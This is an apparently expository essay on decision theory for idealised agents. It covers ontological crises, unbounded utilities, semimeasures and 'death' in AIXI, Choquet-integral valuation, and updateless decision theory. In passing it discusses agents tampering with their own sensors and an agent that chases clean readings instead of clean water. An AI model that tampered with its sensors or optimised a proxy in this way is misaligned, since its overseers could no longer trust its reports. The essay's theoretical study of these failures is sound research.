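This agent takes the best action by its own beliefs and isn't trying to deceive itself. It would choose the same action at any probability above 0.585 for the disinfectant. The protection against tampering therefore depends on how accurately the prior describes what the available actions do to the sensors and to the things they measure. Hibbard's evidence that his agents avoid self-delusion also consists of examples, and he says he has not proved it for any broad class of agents.

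### When U uses terms that a hypothesis lacks

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states or objects that a model uses to describe the world. A utility function over observations would avoid the crisis, since the possible observations stay the same, but de Blanc cares about what the agent does to its environment.

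His solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one. The translation, φ, is a matter of degree. For each new state, it assigns weights to the old states that sum to 1, and the utility of a new state is then a weighted average:

U(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) · U(old state)

To choose φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second translation in the opposite direction and looks for the pair with which each model most closely reproduces the other's behavior. He translates a new state into the old model, applies an action there and translates the result back. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts for that action. He applies the same test starting from the old model, and also compares what the agent would observe. He measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows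 as one becomes a worse approximation of the other, and he chooses the pair with the smallest total.

He tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. A simple search program, started from random translations, found several solutions, and the best result of ten runs is below. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing in the second place from the left:

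| Place in the new model | Corresponding place in the old model | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (weight 0.503) or 3 (weight 0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect. For the other goal, the middle of the corridor is worth 0.503, about half as much as the second place. This value is a compromise between two translations. The agent in the middle may know exactly where it is, but no observation could reveal whether that place is "really" the old second place or the old third one. In the well example, by contrast, the keeper's expected utility of 0.931 reflects ignorance of a fact, and testing the water would turn it into 1 or 0.

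De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. This works in the corridor because the agent can see the ends, but it works less well for things the agent can't observe. Suppose a well may contain a second poison that the strip doesn't detect, that the agent's actions don't affect, and that never changes any later observation. If both models include this poison, a translation that swaps "present" and "absent" passes de Blanc's test as well as the correct one does. The method can therefore reverse a preference about the second poison, even though U is about this kind of unobservable fact.

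In practice, de Blanc expects an agent to assign probabilities to many ontologies. The programmer would define U in one of them, and an automatic procedure would translate it into all the others before anyone turned the agent on. Every ontology would then have its own version of U, and the agent could average over them to get E[U | h]. De Blanc describes his procedure as ad hoc. It covers only models that have finitely many states and share the same actions and observations, and the calculation is intractable for large models.

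He also questions the boundary between being unsure which model is right and being unsure which state the world is in. This boundary can be arbitrary. In the example of the two districts, a single program could include the district as another hidden state, and Hibbard's agent would then average over the districts after all. De Blanc suggests giving the agent one large model, defining utilities for only some of its states and having the agent generalize to the rest, but he doesn't explain how the agent would generalize.

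### Searching every universe for gliders

Another approach is to define U on every possible universe from the start, so that it doesn't have to be translated later. Vanessa Kosoy's essay *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* does this for an agent that lives in the Game of Life. Each cell of the game's grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. A glider is a small pattern of live cells that moves diagonally across the grid. The agent wants as many gliders as possible in the part of the grid it can affect, and it discounts later ones.

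As long as the agent is certain that it lives in the Game of Life, this utility function is complete. Kosoy wants an agent that can doubt this and look for gliders wherever they turn up, for example in a game running on a computer in our universe. The construction works as follows:

1. A universe is any infinite sequence of zeros and ones.
2. A fixed encoding, f, pairs every sequence with one way of filling in the grid over time. The cells don't have to follow the rules of the game.
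3. The utility function finds the cells that do follow the rules and counts the gliders among them, with the same discount as before. It then subtracts an amount for the cells that break the rules.

U now has a value for every sequence, so calculating an expected utility requires only a probability for each one. Kosoy uses Solomonoff's weights, which are higher for sequences that short programs can produce.

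A reader asked in the comments whether such a function could recognize a game running on his computer. Kosoy replied that it could. If one program generates a description of our universe and another extracts the game's cells from it in the format that f uses, the two together form a program that generates a sequence with gliders in it. The extracting program is fairly short, because computers store the cells in an orderly way, so the sequence gets a significant weight. The agent's actions affect what the combined program produces, so the agent has a reason to protect the game.

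Another commenter thought that this left out the hard part. People value things at a high level of description, while physics describes the world at the lowest level. If f has to pick out gliders in a physical universe, where they may exist only as software, then defining f is most of the problem. The alternative is to hope that the search for short programs will find the high-level description by itself. The commenter expected the search to find models of physics and doubted that any high-level concepts it found would be the ones humans use.

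Kosoy answered that f doesn't have to recognize anything, because the extracting programs do that and the agent considers all of them. f can simply fill in the cells in a fixed order, with 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one. This is a reasonable answer for gliders, which have an exact definition and which a short program can read out of a computer's memory, but it is less helpful for clean water or happy dogs. Kosoy suggests that human preferences probably have a similar form, with the Game of Life replaced by an innate model of people, their emotions and how they interact. Somebody would have to write that model down before an agent could search for anything that fits it, so the commenter's objection still applies to human preferences.

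The two also disagreed about how much the choice of f matters. Replacing one encoding with another changes the weight of any grid history by a factor of at most about 2^K, where K is the length of the shortest program that converts between them. If that program is 20 bits long, the factor is about a million. Kosoy compared this to the choice of programming language in Solomonoff's theory, which also changes the weights by a bounded factor and matters little to an agent with a lot of evidence. The commenter replied that a bad choice of language leads to at most about K wrong predictions, because observations correct it, whereas an agent gets no such evidence about its utilities. Someone could even design f to make the agent take some silly action whatever it saw. Kosoy agreed that f affects behaviour in this way, but argued that a language that made the agent take the same action would be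 about as complicated as the encoding.

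## When the prior does not fix an expectation

The proof that E[U | h] ranks policies correctly assumes that the expectation exists and that the probabilities sum to 1. Both assumptions can fail for an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. If its utilities are unbounded, their expectation may not converge. If some of its hypotheses stop making predictions partway through a history, the probabilities of the possible continuations sum to less than 1.

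### Utilities that outgrow their probabilities

Suppose each clean well, anywhere, adds 1 to the utility of the keeper of the well. Longer programs in its prior have lower weights, but a slightly longer program can describe a world with far more clean wells. If the programs write numbers as text, at 8 bits per character, then replacing 9^9 with 9^9^9 takes 16 more bits and divides the weight by 65,536. The number of wells grows from 387 million to a number with about 370 million digits. Each further "^9" reduces the weight by the same factor and increases the number even more, so the products of weight and utility grow without limit, and their sum, the expected utility, has no finite value.

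Peter de Blanc proved a general result of this kind in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*. He makes five assumptions:

1. In each cycle the agent acts and the environment returns a perception, which depends only on the agent's actions so far.
2. The prior gives every computable environment of this kind a positive probability.
3. A computable function gives a positive lower bound on each of these probabilities. Weights that halve with every additional bit satisfy this.
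4. U depends only on the infinite sequence of the agent's perceptions.
5. U has no upper limit, and a computer can confirm this. Some program reads the beginnings of perception sequences that are compatible with the agent's history and gives lower bounds on their utility, and these bounds go as high as one likes.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If U also has no lower limit, in the same sense, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. (De Blanc's abstract states this stronger conclusion for any unbounded U, but his theorem applies only when U has neither an upper nor a lower limit.) In either case, the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies.

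De Blanc's abstract warns of one "not-so-plausible" assumption, and he later calls the fourth assumption perhaps the most questionable. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends, and not about the family and friends themselves. He leaves open whether the result extends to other utility functions, but it does extend to that of the keeper who counts clean wells. A program can return exactly the observations in h and still contain any number of clean wells that the keeper never sees. No observation could rule these programs out, so E[U | h] diverges even for a complete, finite history.

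### Why a steeper penalty does not help

De Blanc's proof shows that a designer cannot restore convergence by penalizing long programs more heavily, because no computable penalty is steep enough. He numbers all programs and defines B(n) as the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs before it halts. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If some computable function f stayed above B from some point on, one could write a program that works out its own position m in the list and outputs a number larger than f(m), so B would exceed f after all.

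For each program in the list, de Blanc constructs an environment that first returns the perceptions the agent has already had, then returns a sequence whose utility is at least as large as the program's output. The environment's probability has a lower bound that is a computable function of the program's position in the list. B exceeds the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often, so for infinitely many of these environments, probability times utility is at least 1. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge. Because the environments ignore the agent's actions, the expected utility of every policy fails to converge.

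In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) had already proved a simpler version, in which the agent enters a number and receives a number back. In that version, a computable utility function has convergent expectations exactly when it is bounded.

### What a bound costs

De Blanc suggests several ways to make the expected utility converge. The agent could consider fewer environments, or U could depend on more than perceptions, although that may not be enough. U could also be uncomputable. For example, if the utility of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it, U is unbounded but its expectation is finite. He thinks the simplest solution may be to bound U, which guarantees convergence.

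However, bounding the utility function changes the agent's preferences. Suppose utility is N/(N + 1,000), where N is the number of clean wells, so it never reaches 1. The first clean well adds about 0.001 to utility, while going from one million to two million adds only about 0.0005. If there are already a million clean wells, the agent will refuse a gamble with a 99.9% chance of adding another million and a 0.1% chance of losing them all, even though the gamble would nearly double the expected number.

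The agent's decisions about its own well now also depend on distant wells it will never see. Cleaning one more well is worth 0.001 if there are no other clean wells and about a billionth if there are a million. An agent that gives both possibilities a reasonable probability will therefore choose almost as if it were certain that there are no other clean wells.

A higher bound reduces these distortions but gives more influence to improbable hypotheses. Suppose U is the number of clean wells, up to a maximum of 10^100. If a program needs 200 extra bits to describe a world that reaches the maximum, those bits reduce its weight by a factor of about 10^60, but the program still adds roughly 10^40 to expected utility. The expectation is finite, but it depends almost entirely on worlds for which the agent has no evidence.

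Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition implies that utility is bounded, because every continuous utility function has a highest and a lowest value when there are finitely many actions and observations. Their agents therefore avoid de Blanc's problem, but they still have to deal with missing probability.

### Programs that stop printing

In Solomonoff's theory, the prior probability of a string x is the chance that a universal computer, fed random bits as its program, prints something that begins with x. Some programs print x and then halt, or run forever without printing anything else. They count towards x but not towards any longer string, so the continuations of x have less probability between them than x itself. An assignment of probabilities that allows such a shortfall is a semimeasure. Its defining condition is

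ν(x) ≥ Σ ν(xa)

where the sum runs over every symbol a that could come next. In an ordinary probability distribution, the two sides are equal. As Jan Leike puts it in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Solomonoff's prior gives a positive probability to the observed string being finite. AIXI's prior has the same property, with the agent's actions as additional input.

No algorithm can identify all the programs that stop printing, for the same reason that none can solve the halting problem, so we cannot remove them all. But a computer can run all programs in parallel and add a program's weight to the total for x once it has printed x. This total never falls, and it approaches the true value from below. Functions that a computer can approximate in this way are called "lower semicomputable".

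Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* uses the fact that a lower semicomputable probability distribution, which a computer can approximate from below, is fully computable if none of its probability is missing. In that case, the rising estimates for all other strings of the same length also put an upper limit on the probability of a string x. A prior that covers every computable distribution can't be computable, so if it is lower semicomputable, some of its probability has to be missing.

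Leike and Hutter also consider the prior that would be left if one could remove the programs that stop. This prior is not even limit computable, meaning no algorithm can produce a sequence of answers that converges to the right one.

### Death, or no prediction

Suppose that two continuations are possible after some history. A has probability 0.5 and utility 1, and B has probability 0.3 and utility 0.4. The remaining 0.2 of the probability is missing.

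Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. When it dies, the environment returns no further perception. The agent's policy needs one to choose the next action, so the agent never acts again. They prove that a reward-maximizing agent behaves as if the missing probability belonged to one extra perception, which gives a reward of 0 and repeats forever once it occurs. If death is worth 0, the expected utility in the example is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.62.

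When death is assigned a value of 0, adding a constant to every reward can change the agent's choices. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 0.5 at each of ten steps or die at once. Living is worth 5 and death 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, living is worth −5 and death stays at 0, so the agent chooses to die. With an ordinary probability distribution, the same subtraction would not change the agent's choices. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could shift rewards in this way to build an agent that destroys itself once it is competent enough to do so, though they note that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

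If an agent cares about the world, its death should have the same utility as the world without it. If the keeper treats the well and then dies, the villagers still have clean water and U is still 0.7. But a program that stops before the villagers drink may contain no later state of the water for U to apply to.

Martin and colleagues also show that experience makes death seem less likely to the agent, whatever the real danger. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with a probability of 10% at each step. The prior also contains a safe version of this environment that divides that 10% among the other outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Each step the agent survives is evidence for the safe version, and only death could count against it, but the agent can't learn from its own death. If the two versions start with equal weight, the dangerous one has about 1/194 of the weight of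 the safe one after the agent survives 50 steps. In any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the chance of dying at the next step goes to zero along the sequence of actions it actually takes.

This doesn't apply to actions the agent avoids. If walking along a cliff is safe and jumping off is fatal, an agent that never jumps gets no evidence that jumping is safe. The interpretation of missing probability therefore matters most early in the agent's life and for actions it hasn't tried.

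Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the chance of death. A program that gets stuck in a calculation stops making predictions, but this needn't mean that anything happens to the agent. They argue that treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what follows is just as natural. In the example, the agent then knows only that A has a probability between 0.5 and 0.7 and that B has the rest.

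A range of probabilities generally doesn't determine a single expected utility. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) gives the example of a coin whose probability of heads is known only to lie between 28% and 70%. A ticket that costs 0.5 and pays 1 on heads has an expected gain between −0.22 and 0.20, so maximizing expected utility doesn't settle whether to buy it.

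### The lowest expectation

One way to get a definite number is to take the lowest expectation that the range allows. In the example, this means giving all of the missing 0.2 to B:

| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| death, with a utility of 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 | 0.62 |
| unknown continuation, worst case | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.70 |
| rescaling A and B to sum to 1 | 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 0.4 | 0.775 |

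The last row uses Solomonoff's remedy, normalization, which keeps the ratio between the continuations' probabilities. It gives the same result as valuing death at 0.775, the average utility of the two continuations. The choice of treatment can affect what the agent does. If it could have a certain utility of 0.66 instead, it would take that only under the first treatment. It would take a certain 0.74 under the first two but not the third.

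Wyeth and Hutter calculate the worst case with the Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For a utility function u that is never negative, it is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db

where b runs from 0 upwards and ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the semimeasure gives to a utility of at least b. In the example, both continuations are worth at least 0.4, so up to that level the probability is 1, wherever the missing part belongs. Between 0.4 and 1, only A is good enough, and the semimeasure gives it 0.5. The integral is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70.

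This agrees with the table because of a theorem of Gilboa and Schmeidler, which Wyeth and Hutter apply to semimeasures. For a bounded u, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expectation of u across all probability distributions that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does.

The two interpretations are closely related, since Wyeth and Hutter show that the Choquet integral is also an ordinary expectation over histories that may end. Each history that ends gets the utility of its worst possible continuation, or the limit of ever worse ones if none is worst. An agent that assumes the worst about an unknown future therefore behaves like one that expects to die and assigns death that worst-case utility, which is 0.4 in the example.

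The death interpretation is more flexible because it lets a designer assign any utility to each history that ends. If dying is better than the worst continuation, as it might be for a keeper who has just treated the well, there may be no Choquet integral of the agent's utilities over infinite histories that gives the same result.

### When the two readings agree

Researchers usually calculate AIXI's value with the "recursive" value function, which weights each discounted reward by the probability that the agent lives to receive it. An older definition, the "iterative" one, counts rewards only in histories that continue forever. Leike and Hutter give an example in which the two definitions lead to different choices. One action brings a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The other brings a tiny reward, and then the environment continues forever with no further reward. The agent takes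 the tiny reward under the iterative definition and the reward of 1 under the recursive one.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals the recursive value when the set of possible rewards is finite, includes 0 and has no negative members. The worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 at every step, which has the same value as dying.

The equality fails if 0 is not a possible reward. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 always brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 1/2 chance that the environment ends before the reward arrives. The discount factors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1 by either method. Always taking action 2 has a recursive value of 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3.

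Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral is higher than this. It is high enough to reverse the choice. If the missing probability stands for an unknown continuation, every step of that continuation still brings a reward of at least 1. Always taking action 2 is then worth at least 1, plus an extra 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3 from the rewards of 2, which makes 4/3, so the agent prefers action 2. That is a bad mistake if the environment really does end, but reasonable if the program has only stopped making predictions.

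The equality also fails if rewards can be negative. With rewards between −1 and 0, the recursive value function gives death a value of 0, which is the best outcome, whereas the Choquet integral counts a reward of −1 for every step after the predictions stop. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the expectation under every compatible distribution by the same amount, so it lowers every policy's Choquet integral by that amount too. Shifting the reward scale therefore doesn't make an agent that uses the Choquet integral suicidal.

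### What a computer can approximate

Wyeth and Hutter also find that the worst case can be easier to approximate. Suppose the computer has not yet run all the relevant programs for long enough, so it has found a probability of only 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B. The other 0.5 is missing for now, and further calculation will reduce it to 0.2:

| Treatment of the missing part | Estimate so far | Final value |
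|---|---|---|
| worst case | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| death, with a utility of 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| rescaling | 0.88 | 0.775 |

The worst-case estimate can't fall as the calculation continues, because it already assigns all of the missing probability to the worst continuation. The other two estimates can fall when more of the probability turns out to belong to B. Treating the missing probability as death with a utility of 0 would not cause this problem here, since both continuations have higher utility, but it would if some continuations had negative utility.

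Wyeth and Hutter show that the worst-case value of the best policy is lower semicomputable if the utility function is nonnegative, continuous and lower semicomputable. They note that the value under the death interpretation is not lower semicomputable in general. The two values are equal for AIXI with nonnegative rewards, so the worst-case value has this advantage only with other rewards or more general utility functions.

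An agent that could approximate these values from below would still not know which action is best. If its current estimates for two actions are 0.6 and 0.5, the second may later overtake the first, and the agent cannot tell when to stop calculating. Leike and Hutter show, however, that with the recursive value function an algorithm can converge on a policy whose value is within any chosen margin of the best.

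Ease of approximation is also not a reason to expect the worst. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. An optimist with the same ignorance could assign the missing 0.2 to A and get 0.82. The pessimist's 0.70 is at least a lower bound on the expectation under every compatible distribution, and this kind of guarantee makes worst-case choice attractive. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that a philosophically justified way of normalizing the semimeasure might be an alternative, but they don't offer one.

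## Updating, and worlds that respond to the whole policy

An agent with a prior and a utility for every complete history can choose its whole policy before it observes anything, or it can update on each observation and then decide what to do. For the keeper of the well, both methods have led to the same actions. They can lead to different actions if the agent replaces its prior, or if the world responds to what the agent would have done in situations that never arise.

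### Deciding now or deciding later

Suppose the strip has shown "clean" and the keeper can dip a second strip, whose errors are independent of the first one's. Leaving the well alone is worth 0.931 at this point, and the second reading will change that:

| Second reading | Probability | Expected utility of leaving the well alone |
|---|---|---|
| "clean" | 0.845 | 0.992 |
| "poison" | 0.155 | 0.600 |

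The probability-weighted average of the last column is 0.931. Today's expected utility equals the expected value of tomorrow's, by the same law of total expectation that justified the conversion. A single reading will raise or lower the agent's expected utility, but the expected change is zero because today's figure already includes any change the agent could expect.

The keeper can see today that it should leave the well alone after a second "clean" reading and treat it after a "poison" reading, when treatment is worth 0.7 and leaving the well alone only 0.6. The action after a "poison" reading affects only the histories with that reading, so the best policy takes the best action for each reading. Updating only rescales the numbers being compared, so the keeper will make the same choice tomorrow.

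Like the conversion itself, this argument assumes that the world responds only to actions the agent has already taken.

### A new prior and an old table

Suppose that before the keeper reads its only strip, it looks into how the factory makes them. It comes to think that this strip has a 0.6 chance of being stuck on "clean" whatever the water contains. The keeper had never considered this, so its prior gave the possibility no probability, and no observation can raise a probability from zero. It needs a new prior:

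| | strip shows "clean" | strip shows "poison" |
|---|---|---|
| well is clean | 0.576 | 0.024 |
| well is poisoned | 0.256 | 0.144 |
| total | 0.832 | 0.168 |

If the strip now shows "clean", the water is clean with probability 0.576/0.832 = 0.692. That is below the 0.7 from treatment, so a keeper that recomputes its utilities treats the well, while one that stored its table of utilities still uses the old 0.931 and leaves the well alone. The second keeper can't correct the entry from the table alone, because the conversion can't be reversed.

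The case for recomputing is that the keeper cares about the water, and 0.931 depends on a belief about the strip that the keeper no longer holds. Using the stored table loses little value in this example, because following the strip is worth 0.694 under the new beliefs and always treating is worth 0.7.

The loss can be much larger if the agent can choose its strips. Suppose there are two brands. The keeper thought them equally accurate when it filled in its table, but it now believes that the second always shows "clean". By the stored utilities, the first brand is worth 0.834. The second is worth 0.931, because it is certain to lead to the history with that stored utility. Combining the old utilities with the new probabilities therefore makes the keeper seek clean readings rather than clean water. It picks the brand it believes to be useless and leaves the well alone, which is worth 0.6 by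 its own beliefs.

The case for storing starts from the old prior, by which a keeper that stops trusting its strip and always treats the well gets 0.7 instead of 0.834. A keeper that foresaw this change would give up as much as 0.134 to prevent it. It might need to, for instance if a seller of water treatment tells keepers that their strips don't work. Other people can also profit from a predictable change of mind. After a "clean" reading, the keeper would pay 0.93 for a ticket that pays 1 if the well was clean. A trader who knows that the keeper is about to stop trusting its strip can sell it the ticket and buy it back the next day for 0.70, without anyone testing the water. Ordinary updating gives the trader no such opportunity, because he can't know which way the price will move.

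To avoid both problems, the agent would have to store its prior along with its utilities, and choose as if it had never had the new thought. It would then be consistent, but if the strip is stuck, it would get 0.6 instead of the 0.7 it would get by always treating.

Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, points out in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) that an agent can expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones, as long as it doesn't already know in detail what those later beliefs will be. A keeper has no reason to lock in the old table if it trusts whatever will change its mind, but it does have a reason if it expects a sales pitch.

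Philosophers call what happened to the keeper "awareness growth", and they disagree about which rules govern it. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew extends the arguments for conditioning on new evidence to cover new possibilities, and finds that they support several different rules, some of which seem too weak and others too strong. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, De Canson argues that orthodox Bayesian theory can treat the change as a refinement of possibilities the agent already had. Refinement alone would not be enough for the keeper, because splitting the 0.04 it gave to a "clean" reading from a poisoned well into stuck strips and ordinary errors leaves the total at 0.04 and the utility at 0.931. The utility falls to 0.692 only if the total changes.

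### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov describes a game in which the world also responds to what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Omega, an honest being that can predict people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Omega explains these rules, tells you the coin landed tails, and asks for the $100.

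Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing was worth nothing. But an agent that updates on tails compares a loss of $100 with no loss and refuses. Nesov notes that if you had heard about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing. He rules this out by having Omega explain the game only after the toss.

A similar problem arises, without a coin toss, when a bank scans its customers' brains and lends only to those who would repay. An agent that would reconsider after getting the money would see no benefit in repaying, so the bank never lends to it.

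A reinforcement learner that estimates the value of each action won't learn from experience to pay Omega either. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied such learners in environments that respond to the policy, and proved that they can settle on a policy only if every action in it is optimal given that policy. After tails, refusing is always $100 better than paying, so the learner can't settle on paying, however often the coin lands heads and Omega rewards a policy of paying.

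Not everyone agrees that an agent should pay. Schwarz's essay *On Functional Decision Theory* criticizes a related theory that judges a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent. In one of its cases, a predictor puts a million dollars in a transparent box only for people it expects to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Schwarz argues that once you see the boxes, it is rational to take both, since doing so always gets you $1,000 more, even though most people who take both find the first box empty. On this view, an agent can benefit from being disposed to act irrationally. The same reasoning favours keeping the $100.

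### Choosing the whole policy

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) laid out the approach that became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai treats the agent as an algorithm S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output. A possible world is a program that runs S. The agent has a utility function over what happens when these programs run and, in the simplest case, assigns each program a probability that it never revises. One can also read these probabilities as how much the agent cares about each program. For each possible output, the agent works out how the programs would run if S returned that output for X, then chooses the output with the highest expected utility.

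Programs that never give S the input X usually run the same way whatever S would return for it, so they don't affect the comparison, and the agent doesn't need to update to exclude them. Omega's prediction is an exception. In Dai's version of the game, the agent starts with $100. If it pays, it ends up with nothing or $10,100 depending on how the coin lands, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it keeps its $100 either way, so paying is better by an average of $4,950, which is Nesov's figure.

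An agent that follows UDT can still learn. In another of Dai's examples, the agent draws all the balls, one at a time, from an urn that starts with five red and five white ones. Before each draw it states a probability of red, and it scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The best policy is to state the share of red among the balls left, as an updating agent would. This policy scores about −7.98 in total for every order of the colours, compared with −10 for always saying one half.

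Dai's original rule considers one output at a time, which can go wrong when the best response to one observation depends on the response to another. Suppose Omega does something worth 10,000 if the agent's policy answers "yes" on one side of the coin and "no" on the other. An agent that answers at random in both cases succeeds half the time, and changing its answer in only one case wouldn't help. In 2010 Dai revised the rule so that the agent chooses the whole policy at once and then follows it. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) states both versions precisely. Choosing the whole policy means accepting some regret, because on tails an agent that pays Omega ends up $100 worse off than one that refuses.

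### A benefit that nobody sees

In Nesov's game, an agent that wins sees the $10,000 arrive. In an illustrative variant, the agent never sees the benefit. On tails, Omega asks the agent for 100 units of utility. On heads, Omega does good worth 10,000 units somewhere the agent will never look, if the agent's policy is to pay on tails. Under the prior, the policy of paying still has an expected utility of 4,950, and the policy of refusing has an expected utility of 0.

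The agent now has the same complete history on heads whether or not the good happens. Give that history any fixed utility x:

| Policy | Utility on heads | Utility on tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | x | −100 | x/2 − 50 |
| refuse | x | 0 | x/2 |

Refusing is 50 better whatever x is. A table with one expected utility per history therefore gives the wrong answer, even if the agent chooses its whole policy at once. The utility of "heads" has to depend on the policy, with 10,000 for policies that pay on tails and 0 for policies that refuse.

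Entering 9,900 for "tails, and the agent pays" gives the right answer in this game, because it credits the payment with the benefit it brings about on heads. But 9,900 is not the expected utility of the worlds with that history, and the entry would have to change if the coin weren't fair. In the game where the agent has to give different answers, no choice of entries works if the agent can't observe the benefit. There are then four histories, one for each side of the coin and each answer, and each policy's expected utility is half the sum of two entries. The two policies with different answers together use each of the four entries once, and so do the two policies with the same answer, so the two pairs have the same total expected utility. No table can therefore rank both policies with different answers above both of the others.

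Some of the earlier proof survives. For any given policy π,

expected U = Σ P(h | π) · E[U | h, π]

This is true however the world responds to π. When the world responds only to the actions in h, the second factor doesn't depend on the rest of the policy, so each history has a single utility. If only the first factor depends on the whole policy, the agent has to choose the policy as a whole but can still use a single utility for each history.

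The XOR Blackmail puzzle illustrates the second situation. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which cost $10,000 to remove. A predictor sends the owner a letter if the house has termites or the owner would respond by paying $100, but not if both are true. Owners who would pay get the letter 99% of the time and lose $199 on average, while owners who wouldn't pay get it 1% of the time and lose $100 on average. All of these costs appear in the owner's history. A policy of paying makes the letter more likely without reducing the chance of termites, so the best policy is not to pay.

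In the post series *UDT1.01*, the pseudonymous Diffractor (2024) tries to turn updateless choice into something a computer could run. The first post defines utility as a function from completed histories to numbers between 0 and 1. A history is a string of observations, so even the cost of an action affects utility only if a later observation reflects it. The environment takes the agent's whole policy and the history so far, and returns probabilities for the next observation. *UDT1.01* can therefore represent Nesov's game and XOR Blackmail, but it can represent the unseen benefit only if one adds an observation of the benefit or makes utility depend on the policy too. Dai's version needs neither change, because its utility function applies to everything that happens in a program, including the parts that S never sees.

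Utility can in principle depend on the policy, but the table of utilities becomes enormous. With two possible observations, two actions and ten steps, there are about 10^308 deterministic policies, and each history could have a different utility under each policy. That is also far too many policies to search by brute force for the best one, even when utility depends only on the history.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives a different reason why a history's utility can depend on the policy. Its agents regard themselves as part of the universe they predict, so they predict their own actions along with their observations. An agent's own cooperation, for example, is evidence that a similar agent elsewhere will also cooperate. The probability of the agent's actions then differs between hypotheses, so it no longer cancels from Bayes' rule.

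### What ordinary updating leaves out

An agent can update and still choose what it would have chosen in advance if it keeps track of more than its new probabilities. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* explains an update rule of Vanessa Kosoy's that does this. After observing h, the agent keeps λ, the probability that h would happen, and b, the part of its expected utility that comes from h not happening. It then maximizes

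λ · E[U | h] + b

For the keeper who reads "clean", λ is 0.58. If its plan after "poison" is to treat the well, b is 0.42 × 0.7 = 0.294. Leaving the well alone gives 0.58 × 0.931 + 0.294 = 0.834, and treating it gives 0.58 × 0.7 + 0.294 = 0.7. λ and b are the same for either action, so the keeper would still make the right choice without them.

In the game with the unseen benefit, λ is 0.5 after tails, but b is 5,000 if the agent pays and 0 if it refuses. Paying is therefore worth 0.5 × (−100) + 5,000 = 4,950 in total, and refusing is worth 0. An agent that ignores b compares −100 with 0 and refuses. In XOR Blackmail, the agent's response also changes λ.

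Kosoy's environments respond only to actions, but her agents consider a set of environments and prepare for the worst one. Which environment is worst can depend on the policy, so b can vary with the policy too. This captures some games with predictors, but not necessarily all.

### Following a mistake for ever

The case for paying Omega depends on the prior. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* invented "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If one of the two is about to appear, paying Omega is the better policy only if the probability of No-mega is below about 33%. An updateless agent chooses its policy using its prior and never changes it after learning which one it has met.

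In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), Wyeth argues that an updateless agent can follow a mistake forever. Updating is attractive partly because it keeps beliefs consistent over time, and UDT takes this demand for consistency further. But a prior that captures nothing about reality is just a set of mistaken beliefs. Wyeth usually doesn't worry much about where agents start, because he thinks those with reasonable priors should eventually agree as their evidence accumulates. He thinks this reassurance no longer applies to an updateless agent, because it keeps acting on commitments it would have made before it had the evidence.

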